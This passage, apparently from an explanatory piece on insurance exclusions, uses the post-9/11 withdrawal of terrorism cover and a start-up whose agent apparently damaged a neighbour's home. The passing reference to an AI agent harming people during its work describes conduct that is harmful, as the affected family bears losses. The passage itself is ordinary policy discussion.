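But an exclusion can also stop useful work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they withdrew much of their terrorism cover. Lenders often required that cover, so major construction projects stalled until the government intervened. An exclusion also does not make the start-up with $400,000 repair its agent, and the family next door loses the insurance money that might have rebuilt its home.
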